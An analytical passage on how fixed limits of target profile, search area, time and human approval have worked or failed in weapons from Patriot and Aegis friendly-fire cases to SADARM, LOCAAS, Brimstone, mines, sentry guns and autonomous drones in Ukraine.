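The aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman had launched strikes on Yemen that day, and the Houthis, the movement that controls much of the country, answered with drones and missiles sooner than the Americans expected. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the data network that shares positions between ships and aircraft failed for about three hours that evening. People on the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, but two jets were still returning, and the ship's displays labelled them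 "unknown". The crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired at both. One missile destroyed the first jet after its crew had ejected, and another passed just behind the second. Someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the strike group's watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

The investigation quoted in The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* found that the ship's IFF had failed intermittently in several ways, including not displaying replies in Mode 5, a newer form of IFF. The Army, Navy and Air Force had all started programmes to introduce Mode 5 soon after the Patriot accidents, according to *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5*, a report from DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office. The crew on watch did not know that the IFF was faulty, so they probably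 took the absence of a reply as a sign that an aircraft was hostile. The ship had also had to reduce its radar coverage for a helicopter landing until shortly before it fired.

Despite all this, the investigators held the captain responsible and called the decision to shoot "wrong when measured against the totality of information available". The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the accident to a lack of joint training, of forceful backup on the cruiser and of cohesion in the group. It leaves out the IFF and the data network, so anyone classifying accidents from official summaries would probably attribute this one to human error alone. The Navy evidently took the technical causes seriously, because it spent more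 than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. It also found the IFF problem on other ships and started 15 training initiatives.

### Cases from 2026

The war between the United States and Iran has produced at least two more cases, but investigators do not appear to have published a finding on the cause of either. On 2 March 2026, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the loss to Kuwaiti air defences. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* lists the three jets as friendly-fire losses, citing Central Command. However, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that people familiar with the matter suspected at least one Kuwaiti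 fighter. If they are right, a pilot was involved, and the case may offer little evidence about the criteria of ground-based air defences.

On 4 December, the pilot of an American F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after what Central Command calls "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. The finding is preliminary, and it is unclear whether anything hit the jet (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*).

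People also shoot down their own side by mistake. In 1994, American fighter pilots shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, and an official review found failures of command, communication, coordination and identification. A fair test of fixed criteria would therefore compare their results with those of people doing the same job.

### Which accidents narrower limits would have prevented

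Most of these accidents had several causes, and a narrower limit would have removed only some of them.

| Accident | Causes | Would narrower limits have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Friendly jet met the criteria; criteria too broad for Iraq; IFF failed | Very probably |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Jet classified as a missile; crews reinforced each other's error | Unknown |
| Patriot radar, 2003 | Patriot tracked a friendly jet, which attacked it; each side misidentified the other | Yes, a no-strike zone around known friendly batteries |
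| Jarrett, 1991 | One ship's decoy triggered another ship's gun | Yes, a no-fire sector towards the Missouri |
| Yugiri, 1996 | Officer ordered fire too early | Yes, a block on firing near the towing aircraft |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Crew misread correct data | Only if the crew could not override them |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | IFF and data network failed; captain misjudged the contact | Perhaps |

The Tornado is the clearest case for a tighter target profile. Another possible criterion, based on the RAF board's remark about waiting, is to let the Patriot fire only at an object that has matched the profile continuously for, say, 30 seconds. However, a missile flying at 800 metres a second would come 24 kilometres closer during the wait, and the crew had only about a minute in total.

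Limits on area could have prevented more of these accidents than a better target profile could. A no-fire sector would have protected the Missouri whatever the Jarrett's gun was tracking, but it would also have left a gap in the frigate's own defence. The Defense Science Board's safe corridors work on the same principle. They suit a base far behind the front, but a carrier's jets have to land on the same ship that the enemy is targeting. A permanent no-fire corridor to the Truman would have left it exposed to Houthi missiles flying along that route. Opening the corridor only during landings would have reduced that danger, but people on the Gettysburg believed the landings were over and might have closed it while jets were still returning.

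A cap on engagements might have done more to protect the second jet, which the Gettysburg fired at within about a minute of firing at the first. If the ship had needed fresh confirmation of each target after the first shot, the radio call might have arrived in time. In a mass attack, however, the same pause could let a real missile through.

IFF is a weak basis for any of these limits when the rule is to fire unless a friendly reply arrives, because a broken transponder, missing codes or a display fault all remove the reply and make firing more likely. If the rule instead requires positive evidence that an object is hostile, the same faults cannot make a friendly aircraft look more dangerous, but the crew must find that evidence elsewhere, often in less than a minute.

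### Why inquiries give no accident rate

The rate at which Patriots attacked their own side in 2003 depends on the denominator used. *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004), a report on an investigation by the television programme *60 Minutes*, counts 12 uses of the system, three of them (25%) against friendly targets. The Defense Science Board describes only two of these incidents as Patriot firings. The other denominators below come from the Board's figures.

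| Divide the two shootings by | Result |
|---|---|
| Nine enemy missiles engaged plus two friendly aircraft | 18% |
| 41,000 coalition sorties | 1 in 20,500 |
| Possible sightings of friendly aircraft by Patriots, "in the millions" | About 1 in a million, or less |

A commander deciding whether to believe an alert needs something like the first figure, while a pilot judging the risk of the flight home needs something like the second. Even the second is very uncertain. If such accidents occur independently, two in 41,000 sorties are compatible, with 95% confidence, with a true rate between about one in 170,000 and one in 5,700. Many of those sorties never came within range of a Patriot, so the risk to those that did was higher.

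Inquiries also begin with an accident, so they provide little evidence about the times when the same faults did no harm. The Gettysburg's IFF had failed several times before that night, and other ships had the same software problem. More than 30 American warships had taken part in the sustained fighting. To estimate how much a fault raised the risk, investigators would have to count the nights when the equipment failed and nobody fired on friendly forces, but few crews write a report when they correctly doubt an alert.

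The known errors are not a representative sample either. An air force always notices when one of its jets fails to return, and the pilots' families and commanders want an explanation. But if a missile sinks a fishing boat far from shore, the navy that fired it may never learn what it hit.

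## Ground-attack weapons, mines and sentry guns built with fixed limits

Armies have used land weapons limited, like the Harpy and the anti-ship Tomahawk, by a target profile, a bounded search area and a time after which the weapon destroys itself. They include artillery shells that search for vehicles, a British anti-tank missile, scattered mines and sentry guns on borders. Several have been used in combat, and some operated without human supervision once a soldier had fired or laid them.

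### A small search area and a large one

SADARM (Sense and Destroy Armor) is an American 155-millimetre artillery shell for use against self-propelled guns and other lightly armoured vehicles. Over the target area, the shell releases two submunitions, which spin as they fall and scan the ground with infrared and millimetre-wave sensors. According to Deveraux, each can scan a circle roughly 150 metres across. If a submunition detects a target, it fires a metal slug down at it. If it finds no target, it should destroy itself, according to DOT&E's *Sense and Destroy Armor (SADARM)*, the Pentagon testing office's report for 1998.

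LOCAAS (Low Cost Autonomous Attack System) was a small winged missile that the US Air Force developed to find mobile missile launchers. It had a laser radar and software that compared what the radar found with a library of approved targets. CNAS reports that it could fly 70 miles (113 kilometres) and then search 62 square miles (about 160 square kilometres), about 9,000 times the area one SADARM submunition scans.

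In the hypothetical town from earlier, with 50 non-targets per square kilometre and a 0.001 chance that each meets the criteria, on average 0.05 non-targets per square kilometre would meet them.

| | One SADARM submunition | LOCAAS |
|---|---|---|
| Search area | 0.018 km² | 160 km² |
| Non-targets in the area | 0.9 | 8,000 |
| Expected false matches | 0.0009 | 8 |

Gunners fire more than one shell, however, and a mission of 24 shells, the number in the Army's 1998 test, releases 48 submunitions. If none of their circles overlapped, wrong strikes in the town would average about 0.04 per mission, or one every 24 missions. LOCAAS had a single warhead and could attack only one of its eight false matches, but it would very probably encounter one before it reached a missile launcher.

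LOCAAS also took longer. Aerospace News' *Lockheed Martin Tests LOCAAS* (2005) describes a test that year in which the weapon flew more than 40 nautical miles in about 15 minutes. If a relevant fact changes every two hours on average, as in the earlier example of the town, the user's assessment has a 12% chance of being out of date after a flight that long. For a shell that completes its attack within two minutes, the chance is under 2%.

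### SADARM in tests and in Iraq

SADARM performed poorly in tests before it went to war. GAO's *Army Acquisition* (1993), a report by Congress's auditors, found that it wasn't ready for production because it had failed the Army's reliability standards. In the August 1998 test, soldiers fired 120 shells at real vehicles about 19 kilometres away and got fewer kills than required. The Army wanted 80% of submunitions to work, but at 18 kilometres only 44% did. In earlier tests, crews had aimed using the wind over the target, which troops in combat would not know. When crews had to rely on weather data from near the guns, some submunitions missed.

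With a small search area, a shell that arrives slightly off course finds nothing, as these failures show. Mostly this wastes ammunition and harms nobody, but a shell that lands far from its target could release submunitions that search ground nobody has assessed. In July 1997, one fell six kilometres short, though it failed to release its submunitions. Engineers fixed the fault by adding threads to the joint between the shell's base and body. The tests covered nets, foliage, rain and snow, but DOT&E lists only military vehicles and simulators among the targets, so the results give no value for *q*, the chance that a civilian vehicle meets the criteria.

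The Army nevertheless fired its limited stock of SADARM rounds during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Deveraux reports that the first rounds destroyed a T-55 tank and that SADARM went on to destroy nearly 50 vehicles. Brigadier General Lloyd Austin called it "a keeper", and the Third Infantry Division wrote in its after-action report that it was more lethal than expected. These accounts show that the weapon worked against the Iraqi army, but they cover only enemy losses, so they don't show how often it hit the wrong target.

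People had also done much of the identification before gunners fired a shell. In the division's usual procedure against enemy artillery, a radar located a gun from the shells it fired, an officer checked the position against imagery, and the commander responsible for that ground cleared the strike. If gunners aimed SADARM this way, its sensors had only to find a vehicle near a spot from which someone had just been shelling American troops. A civilian vehicle, such as a farmer's tractor, could still have been parked there, but that would have been unlikely.

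The U.S. Army is still pursuing the idea. It has begun live-fire tests of another anti-armour shell, for mobile targets that are hard to locate, according to its *Army Successfully Conducts First Cannon Delivered Area Effects Munition Test*.

### Why LOCAAS never entered service

Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, writes in a CNAS paper that the Pentagon's leaders rejected LOCAAS because they thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially as the search area or the length of the mission grew. He supports this account with the US directive on autonomy in weapons, which requires a weapon to finish its engagements within the time its commander intended, or else to stop or ask for instructions. But the directive dates from 2012, seven years after the 2005 flight test, so it cannot have caused the original doubts. Deveraux gives the same explanation but cites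 Work for it, so it is not independent evidence.

Air Force questions about the accuracy and reliability of autonomous targeting led planners to add a data link and an operator to LOCAAS, according to FlightGlobal's *LOCAAS seeks to add man-in-loop*. A programme slide, FAS's *LOCAAS Meets Warfighter Needs*, states that restrictions on collateral damage required robust target recognition. The published tests did little to show that LOCAAS could recognise targets that reliably. The journalist Graham Warwick describes a flight in which the missile selected a Scud launcher from an array of tank targets. All of these were military objects. Civilian lorries would have been a better test, because a Scud launcher is itself a heavy eight-wheeled lorry.

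Fear of mistakes was probably not the only reason the Pentagon did not field LOCAAS. In the 2005 test, an operator redirected the missile in flight, so Lockheed Martin already had a prototype of a remedy for mistakes. CNAS notes that the data link added costs and gave the enemy something to attack. Deveraux adds that commanders hesitate to use an expensive munition unless they know a target is there, but a weapon that searches a large area is mainly useful when they do not know. The case is good evidence that American leaders considered larger search areas and longer searches riskier, but not of how often LOCAAS would have hit the wrong vehicle.

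### When the user's own troops enter the area

An army's advance can make its own fixed limits out of date. Before the 2003 invasion, air commanders divided Iraq into kill boxes, fixed areas that aircraft could attack once opened. The Third Infantry Division found that the boxes sped up air strikes but became inflexible once friendly troops approached an open one. Twice, its lead brigade was about to cross the line beyond which aircraft could attack with less coordination. The division recommended moving that line with the ground advance and letting the lowest possible level of command open and close the boxes.

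Air planners also needed 72 to 96 hours to turn a nominated target into a strike. The Third Infantry Division reports that the Iraqis had moved by then and that aircraft once attacked 200 empty revetments, the earth banks that shelter vehicles. The crews could look before they fired or take new instructions by radio. A weapon with no communications link would have kept treating the box as open to attack after American tanks had driven into it. A fixed area therefore suits a weapon that strikes within minutes far better than one that searches for hours in front of an advancing army.

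### Brimstone and the change of enemy

Brimstone is a British air-launched anti-tank missile. Its original version could find its own target by radar. According to the 2017 survey for SIPRI, the crew set the area in which the missile could attack, after judging whether civilians or friendly forces were there. The missile then searched that area for armoured vehicles and rejected objects whose radar images did not match. The British defence website Think Defence quotes the Royal Air Force (RAF) on an "indirect mode" for targets the aircraft cannot see.

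Brimstone entered service in March 2005, when the RAF's opponents in Iraq were insurgents. The RAF later issued an urgent requirement for a second means of guidance, a laser seeker, which would let someone keep a beam on one particular vehicle until the missile hit. Army Technology dates the requirement to May 2008 and says its purpose was to put a person in the loop and reduce collateral damage. CSIS, a Washington think tank, dates it to 2007.

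The specialist press attributes the change to rules of engagement. FlightGlobal reported that the original radar seeker was incompatible with the rules for the conflicts of the time. Defense Media Network's *Dual Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat* adds that the rules required a person to watch the engagement until impact. According to FlightGlobal, the head of the RAF, Sir Glenn Torpy, confirmed the upgrade in June 2008 and said it would give more capability against current targets. He did not mention the rules in that remark, but the two explanations are compatible, because the targets had changed in a way that made the rules necessary.

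The radar may have been able to tell tanks from buses but not buses from pickups, which would explain why two sources seem to disagree about it. SIPRI's survey cites a report that it could reject buses and cars, while Defense Media Network writes that a school bus full of children has much the same signature as a pickup truck full of insurgents. Limiting targets to armoured vehicles probably worked as the designers intended, but it excluded the vehicles the RAF now wanted to hit. Widening the target profile to include pickups would also have included a large share of civilian traffic.

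The missile's developers already knew that it needed more work for use in towns. A briefing to the Precision Strike Association (2006) lists urban environments among the tasks for future seeker software and a data link among future improvements. The RAF also kept the older mode. The *BRIMSTONE datasheet* (2023) from the manufacturer, MBDA, lists laser guidance, laser combined with radar for fast targets among clutter, and a fire-and-forget mode for several targets at once. The crew can therefore choose how much to leave to the missile based on the target and its surroundings.

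### Land mines and the limit on time

A land mine has a tighter limit on area than any of these weapons, because it strikes only where it lies. But its target profile fits almost anyone, and it can stay active for decades. Suppose ten civilians a day walk along a track through a minefield. If the mines stay active for four hours, about two people pass while they are live. The number rises to 150 if the mines stay active for 15 days, and to 73,000 for 20 years. Shortening a mine's life protects only the people who come after it stops working.

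Governments wrote such a time limit into law in 1996, in an amended protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It applies to anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter. At most 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each must also have a backup that deactivates it, so that at most one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. If the two mechanisms fail independently, the backup may fail in no more than 1% of cases, because

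$$0.10 \times 0.01 = 0.001$$

The backup to self-destruction is usually a battery that runs down. This limit does not depend on anything happening at the right moment, because the mine cannot fire without power. A dead battery may stop the self-destruct charge from going off, but it also disables the mine.

The protocol allows mines that soldiers lay by hand to lack both mechanisms if the army marks and guards the perimeter, keeps civilians out with a fence or other means, and clears the mines before it leaves. In effect, the army can control the environment instead of limiting the weapon. But this control depends on the army staying to maintain it, and a retreating army has little time to clear mines.

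The best-known field evidence on self-destructing mines comes from the 1991 Gulf War. Congress's auditors reported in 2002 that American forces had used about 118,000 of them. The Pentagon put the failure rate at 0.01%, which should have left about 12 unexploded. A contractor clearing one of seven battlefield sectors in Kuwait found nearly 2,000. The later protocol would have allowed 11,800 of the 118,000 mines to remain unexploded after 30 days, and 118 to still work after 120 days. The mines in Kuwait might have met that standard, provided nearly all their batteries were dead. But a farmer who finds a mine cannot tell whether its battery is dead, and clearance teams have to treat every one as live.

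The auditors found no evidence that the mines had killed Iraqi soldiers, destroyed vehicles or restricted the enemy's movements. Some American commanders were reluctant to use them because they feared for their own troops and did not want to slow the advance. In its own reviews, the military also criticized units for failing to record minefields or warn others of their location, failures that endanger soldiers even when the mines' timers work.

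### Why most states banned anti-personnel mines

A year after agreeing the protocol, many of the same governments adopted the 1997 Ottawa Convention, a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. Its supporters argued that children as well as soldiers can set off even a short-lived mine. They doubted that armies would maintain fences in the wars where mines did the most harm. They also thought that an exception for advanced mines would favour rich countries and give others a reason to keep their old ones. A 1996 study for the ICRC examined 26 conflicts and concluded that the military value of anti-personnel mines was too limited to justify the harm to civilians.

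The United States asked for exceptions, including one for self-destructing mines mixed with anti-tank mines, and did not sign when the other governments refused. It had a reasonable point, because long-lived mines had caused most of the civilian casualties. But the evidence for short-lived mines came largely from test ranges and a war in a thinly populated desert, and nobody had shown that 15 days was short enough for mines scattered around a village.

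The convention bans anti-personnel mines, which it defines as mines set off by the presence, proximity or contact of a person. It does not ban mines meant for vehicles or charges that a watching soldier detonates. The ban therefore depends on the type of target and on whether a person controls the detonation.

Five parties have since left, citing the threat from Russia. The withdrawals of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February 2026. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the convention's operation, although the convention does not provide for suspension, and a withdrawal by a state at war does not take effect until the war ends. The five states that left are parties to the amended protocol, so its rules on timers, fences and monitoring are again the main treaty limits on their anti-personnel mines.

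Deveraux proposes an "aerial minefield" of loitering munitions that operators could switch off to let friendly or neutral traffic pass. This would largely solve the problem of mines that outlast a war, but setting the target profile is harder. One version would attack only armoured or tracked vehicles. Another would watch a supply route and might attack any group of three or more vehicles, which could include families fleeing a town together.

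### The exemption for sensor-fuzed weapons

Cluster munitions scatter bomblets, many of which fail to explode and then act much like mines. In 1991, American rockets carried more than 600 bomblets each. Congressional auditors estimated that a single launcher's load of 12 rockets could leave 154 to 1,777 unexploded bomblets, and their own side's bomblets killed more than 25 American service members. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans these weapons. It exempts some sensor-fuzed weapons, which search for a vehicle as SADARM does, but only if they meet all five of its conditions.

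| Condition | Main risk it addresses |
|---|---|
| Fewer than ten explosive submunitions | Effects over a wide area |
| Each submunition weighs more than 4 kilograms | Large numbers of small bomblets |
| Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object | Effects over a wide area |
| Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism | Unexploded submunitions |
| Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature | Unexploded submunitions that still work |

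As with minimum engagement criteria, failing one condition of the test is enough for a refusal. But lawyers apply the test to a weapon's design, whereas a weapon applies its engagement criteria to an object in front of it. Germany's SMArt 155 and the Franco-Swedish BONUS, two artillery shells with two submunitions each, fall within the exemption. The American CBU-105 bomb, which releases 40 small warheads, does not. Each warhead can select a vehicle by itself, and one bomb can attack vehicles across an area of about 460 by 150 metres. CNAS writes that the bomb had a "devastating effect" in Iraq in 2003.

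None of the five conditions restricts what kind of target the weapon may engage, so a submunition that detects and engages a single school bus meets the third condition as well as one that engages a tank. The convention also sets no maximum failure rate, unlike the mines protocol, so a weapon with a poorly made self-destruct mechanism could qualify. Evidence from Yemen suggests that a maximum would be useful. Human Rights Watch found unexploded CBU-105 warheads there after strikes by the Saudi-led coalition, although American policy allowed exports only of cluster munitions that left no more than 1% unexploded. The exemption limits how many things one weapon can hit and how long its remains stay dangerous, but the people who fire it still have to make sure that its targets are military.

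### Sentry guns and exclusion zones

A robotic sentry gun is a gun turret that detects people with ordinary and infrared cameras. The SIPRI survey found only three models in 2017: South Korea's SGR-A1 and Super aEgis II, and Israel's Sentry Tech. The Super aEgis II can reportedly detect a person 3 kilometres away by day and 2.2 kilometres away at night. All three rely mainly on heat and movement, so they cannot tell a civilian from a soldier. Some have extra features, such as a sensor that detects explosives under clothing.

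In the formula for expected wrong strikes, *q* is therefore close to one for any civilian who comes within range, so there must be almost no civilians in the area. To keep civilians out, the army declares a strip of land an exclusion zone, fences or patrols it, and treats a person's presence there as a sign of hostile intent, so location takes the place of identification. Some lawyers the survey cites would accept fully autonomous fire where users can reasonably assume there are no civilians and the use of force would be proportionate. Others think a gun that cannot distinguish civilians could never lawfully fire by itself.

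The Demilitarized Zone between North and South Korea is the usual example of such a place. The press reported in 2010 that sentry guns had been installed there, but according to SIPRI's survey, the armistice prohibits such weapons inside the zone and South Korea never deployed them there. Even this zone sometimes contains people whom a gun must not shoot, such as North Korean soldiers defecting on foot. A defector who walks south at night gives off the same heat as an infiltrator.

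Israel placed Sentry Tech guns along the Gaza border and for years barred Palestinians from a strip on the Gazan side. Two UN agencies reported in 2010 that the strip included much of Gaza's farmland and that Israel had not told residents exactly where it began. Farmers and people collecting building rubble kept going in, and Israeli fire killed some of them. The agencies did not separate casualties from sentry guns from those caused by other weapons, but their findings show that a person's presence in such a strip is weak evidence of a threat when people need the land to make a living and can't see its boundary.

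Human approval makes up for some of this. When the SGR-A1 or Sentry Tech detects someone, it alerts an operator, who can speak to the person through the system, issue a warning and decide whether to fire. The SGR-A1 reportedly needs at least an operator and a commander. The Super aEgis II originally did all of this by itself, but prospective buyers feared mistakes and asked for safeguards, so its manufacturer, DODAAM, added a mode in which an operator must enter a password and give the order to shoot. DODAAM told journalists that every customer used that mode, including those guarding air bases in the Gulf. That claim is about ten years old and comes only from the manufacturer. Operators can also switch modes, which is far easier than redesigning the gun.

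Approval also needs a working link. On 7 October 2023, Hamas used drones to attack communication towers and remote-controlled guns along the Gaza border before its fighters crossed. A gun that requires approval cannot fire when the link fails. This protects civilians on an ordinary day but exposes the defenders during an attack. The enemy therefore has good reason to cut the link, and the army has a reason to loosen the approval requirement.

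### What made limits hold on land

The most dependable limits did not depend on the weapon's ability to identify targets. A SADARM submunition searches a small circle because it is falling and its sensors have a short range. A mine's battery runs down even if its electronics fail. These limits can still fail, as they did with the shell that fell six kilometres short, but changes in the civilian population or the enemy's tactics do not weaken them. Limits that relied on recognising a target failed more easily, and limits that relied on keeping people out worked only while someone maintained the fence, closed the kill box or passed on the map of the minefield.

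| Weapon | Main limit | What enforced it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| SADARM | Circle about 150 metres across | The submunition's fall and sensor range | Used in Iraq; nearly 50 vehicles destroyed |
| LOCAAS | Approved targets in a 160 km² area | Navigation and recognition software | Never fielded |
| Brimstone | Armoured vehicles in a set area | Radar recognition | RAF added laser guidance |
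| Self-destructing mines | Active life of hours or days | Timer and battery | Nearly 2,000 unexploded in one sector |
| Sentry guns | Exclusion zone | Fences, patrols and human approval | Users kept human approval |

However, limiting a weapon to a small area or a short life does not make its targets lawful. SADARM could rely on a small circle because gunners already had reason to think that a particular group of enemy vehicles was inside it. The physical limit confined the weapon to the area they had just judged. No similar judgement supported the use of a scattered mine, because its user knew where it lay but not who would step on it.

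Brimstone is the closest thing to a controlled comparison of the effects of domain and setting, because the missile and the air force stayed the same while the enemy and its surroundings changed. The RAF was prepared to let the missile choose targets within a set area when attacking columns of tanks, but its rules required a person to watch until impact when attacking pickup trucks among civilian traffic. Both kinds of target were on land, so the domain cannot explain the difference.

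## Reports from the land war in Ukraine

The RAF planned for a war against tanks but encountered pickup trucks in a different kind of war. In Ukraine, tanks and pickup trucks use the same roads, and jamming often prevents anyone from monitoring a drone all the way to impact.

Jamming is the main reason both armies want autonomy. A small attack drone usually sends video to its pilot by radio, and the pilot steers it over the same link. If the enemy jams the link, the drone is lost unless its onboard computer can continue without the pilot. Both armies also fly drones that trail an optical fibre, which nobody can jam, but the fibre limits their range and can snag or break.

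Accounts of how far autonomy has gone differ widely. In March 2025, Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher who once worked in Ukraine's defence ministry, told Nover in an interview for *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that full autonomy was "really far from actual deployment". A year later, Bondar's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026) concluded that Russia had "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat. Part of the confusion comes from calling all these weapons "AI drones". *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) separates "last mile targeting", in which software takes over late in the flight or after the link fails, from autonomy throughout an engagement, because an objection to one may not apply to the other.

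### A person picks the target and the drone finishes the approach

Most commonly, a pilot finds a vehicle or position on the video and marks it. Software then tracks that object and steers the drone into it, even if the link to the pilot fails on the way. As of August 2026, this was still the only large-scale use of machine vision in attacks, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. In 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), an analyst with Ukraine's 413th drone regiment also described drones that finish their mission after jamming cuts off the operator.

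Such a drone is not an autonomous weapon, because a person has already selected the target, as with a homing torpedo. The main limit is the pilot's choice of target, which has little time to go out of date. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers the last kilometre in 36 seconds. If a relevant fact changes every two hours on average, as in the earlier example of the town, the chance of a change during those 36 seconds is 0.5%. That is reassuring for a vehicle but much less so for a soldier, who may surrender in that time. A pilot who has lost the link can neither see this nor call off the strike. The tracker may also lose a vehicle behind trees and steer the drone into another one that nobody selected.

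The pilot's choice can also become a formality. *«Знайшов – уразив»*, a Radio Svoboda report by Мартищенко, has a headline about finding and hitting targets "without an operator", but the user it quotes describes something between manual control and full autonomy. The software detects the target from a kilometre away and puts a box around it, while the pilot may not see the target at all. A pilot who approves a box around a few pixels is in much the same position as the Patriot crews in 2003, who could not check the symbol on their display.

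Reported success rates are high. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* (2025) quotes Bondar's earlier CSIS report, which found that these systems often need only one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. If each drone has the same independent chance of success, eight or nine per target means a success rate of 11–13%, and one or two means 50–100%. The CSIS report gives 10–20% for drones flown by hand and 70–80% for drones with autonomous navigation. Bondar told Nover that the report was meant to correct exaggerated accounts, so deliberate inflation seems unlikely, though makers and drone units have reasons to report good results. These rates measure only how often drones hit the target the pilot wanted, so they are no evidence that pilots chose the right targets.

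### The drone searches for a class of object

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. According to Meduza, Ukrainian officials and drone experts believe that an operator programs these drones with a destination, such as a petrol station, and that near the end of the flight the drone looks for a kind of object its developers have trained it to recognise, such as a propane tank. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that this drone failed to get round a building and exploded before it reached its target.

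If that account is right, the drone had a set destination, a target profile and a single warhead, and three civilians still died. Better recognition would not have saved them, because the drone apparently did not mistake them for a target. Its users had sent it to a petrol station, where civilians buy fuel, to attack a type of object that is civilian unless its use makes it a military objective. Confining the drone more tightly to the station would not have made the attack safer. The ICRC's proposed limit, which would allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature, would have ruled it out.

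Analysts also expected armies to use such weapons elsewhere first. Soon after the UN's first resolution on autonomous weapons, CEPA, a Washington think tank, predicted that autonomous targeting would probably remain confined to narrow sets of targets, where it is easier to tell military from civilian objects and the risk of collateral damage is limited. A careful army might still keep to such targets, but the parts in the Molniya cost a few hundred dollars and work just as well in a city.

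The evidence that the drone selected its own target is fairly good but comes almost entirely from one side. Meduza lists what investigators found in this and similar drones:

| Finding | What it supports |
|---|---|
| No antenna for an operator, and no radio signals from a group of about six drones | Nobody was steering |
| Camera, small Nvidia computer and stored images of the terrain | The drone could navigate by sight |
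| Code listing the kinds of object to recognise and attack | The drone could select a target |

Only the code is direct evidence about target selection. A drone with no antenna could be flying to fixed coordinates, as cruise missiles have done for decades, and using its camera and computer to stay on course. Ukrainian experts examined the code and described it to the newspaper. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its product, but that does not establish what software was running on it. The Insider and Meduza both retell the same investigation, so neither independently confirms it.

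Bondar makes a similar case about the V2U, another Russian drone, in her April report. Ukrainian technicians found no parts for operator control in the drones they recovered, but enough computing power to recognise objects. Observers had also seen the drones select targets and fly in groups, apparently using painted markings to stay together. The report draws on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and on more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, and "likely" is about as strong a conclusion as such sources can support. The report also mentions civilian casualties from the V2U, although in August Bondar called the Zaporizhzhia strike the first documented case of civilian deaths from an autonomous Russian drone. Both statements can be true if the earlier victims survived or if nobody could document how they died.

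Ukraine has comparable weapons. According to the introduction to an interview in LB.ua, *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), Ukraine's Khartiia brigade uses Bumblebee drones from Swift Beat, former Google chief Eric Schmidt's company. The drone can pick out a particular target from a stored set, lock on and strike, with or without a pilot. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov told the New York Times that Ukraine is also testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select their own targets. Neither account gives a search area, a time limit or a list of permitted targets. Ukraine may well set such limits and keep them secret because publishing them would help the Russians, but outsiders cannot check them.

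### Systems that select people

There is much less public evidence of weapons that search for people by themselves. CIA director John Ratcliffe made the widely repeated claim that Ukrainian AI-guided drones had cut the average survival time of Russian recruits on the battlefield to 20–30 minutes (Dubovyk, 2026, *CIA Director*). His government has supported Ukraine, and "AI-guided" probably covers drones whose pilots chose the target. Even if the figure is accurate, it measures how deadly the drones are and does not show whether a pilot or the drone selected the people killed.

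An earlier claim of this kind was exaggerated as it spread. A UN panel reported that a Turkish Kargu-2 drone might have attacked fighters autonomously in Libya in 2020, and many articles treated this as the first such attack on people. CEPA notes that the panel had no evidence that the drone was in autonomous mode, and that the manufacturer said an operator must approve each strike. The manufacturer had an interest in saying so, and it is still unclear whether the drone attacked autonomously.

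President Volodymyr Zelenskyy told defence-industry workers in 2026 that Ukraine had captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots, and that the Russian soldiers there had surrendered. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* adds that ground robots completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of that year. But it also cites CSIS's finding that people steered the robots by remote control in a comparable operation near Kharkiv in December 2024. Neither the captured position nor the mission count is evidence that robots selected people as targets.

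The surrenders are the most useful part of these reports because they show what a drone's human operator contributes. Near Bakhmut in May 2023, a Russian soldier in a trench signalled to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to give up. Its operators held off the attack and dropped a note telling him to follow the drone, and he followed it to the Ukrainian lines. Ukraine's "I Want to Live" project has published instructions for surrendering to drones since 2022. The procedure needs someone to watch the video, understand the gesture and guide the soldier to safety, so a drone that loses its link before reaching the soldier cannot carry it out.

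Ukraine's published instructions show that an army can tell the enemy in advance which signal to give, and an autonomous weapon could use a fixed rule to recognise that signal. But soldiers who are wounded or have never seen the instructions will not give it.

### A front line with few civilians

The war also offers the best case that fixed limits can work on land. Drones have made a strip along the front, some 20 kilometres deep in places, so dangerous that few civilians remain in much of it. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) describes a Ukrainian front line held increasingly by machines, which cannot surrender. An autonomous weapon searching for tanks there might endanger fewer civilians than an anti-ship missile in a busy strait.

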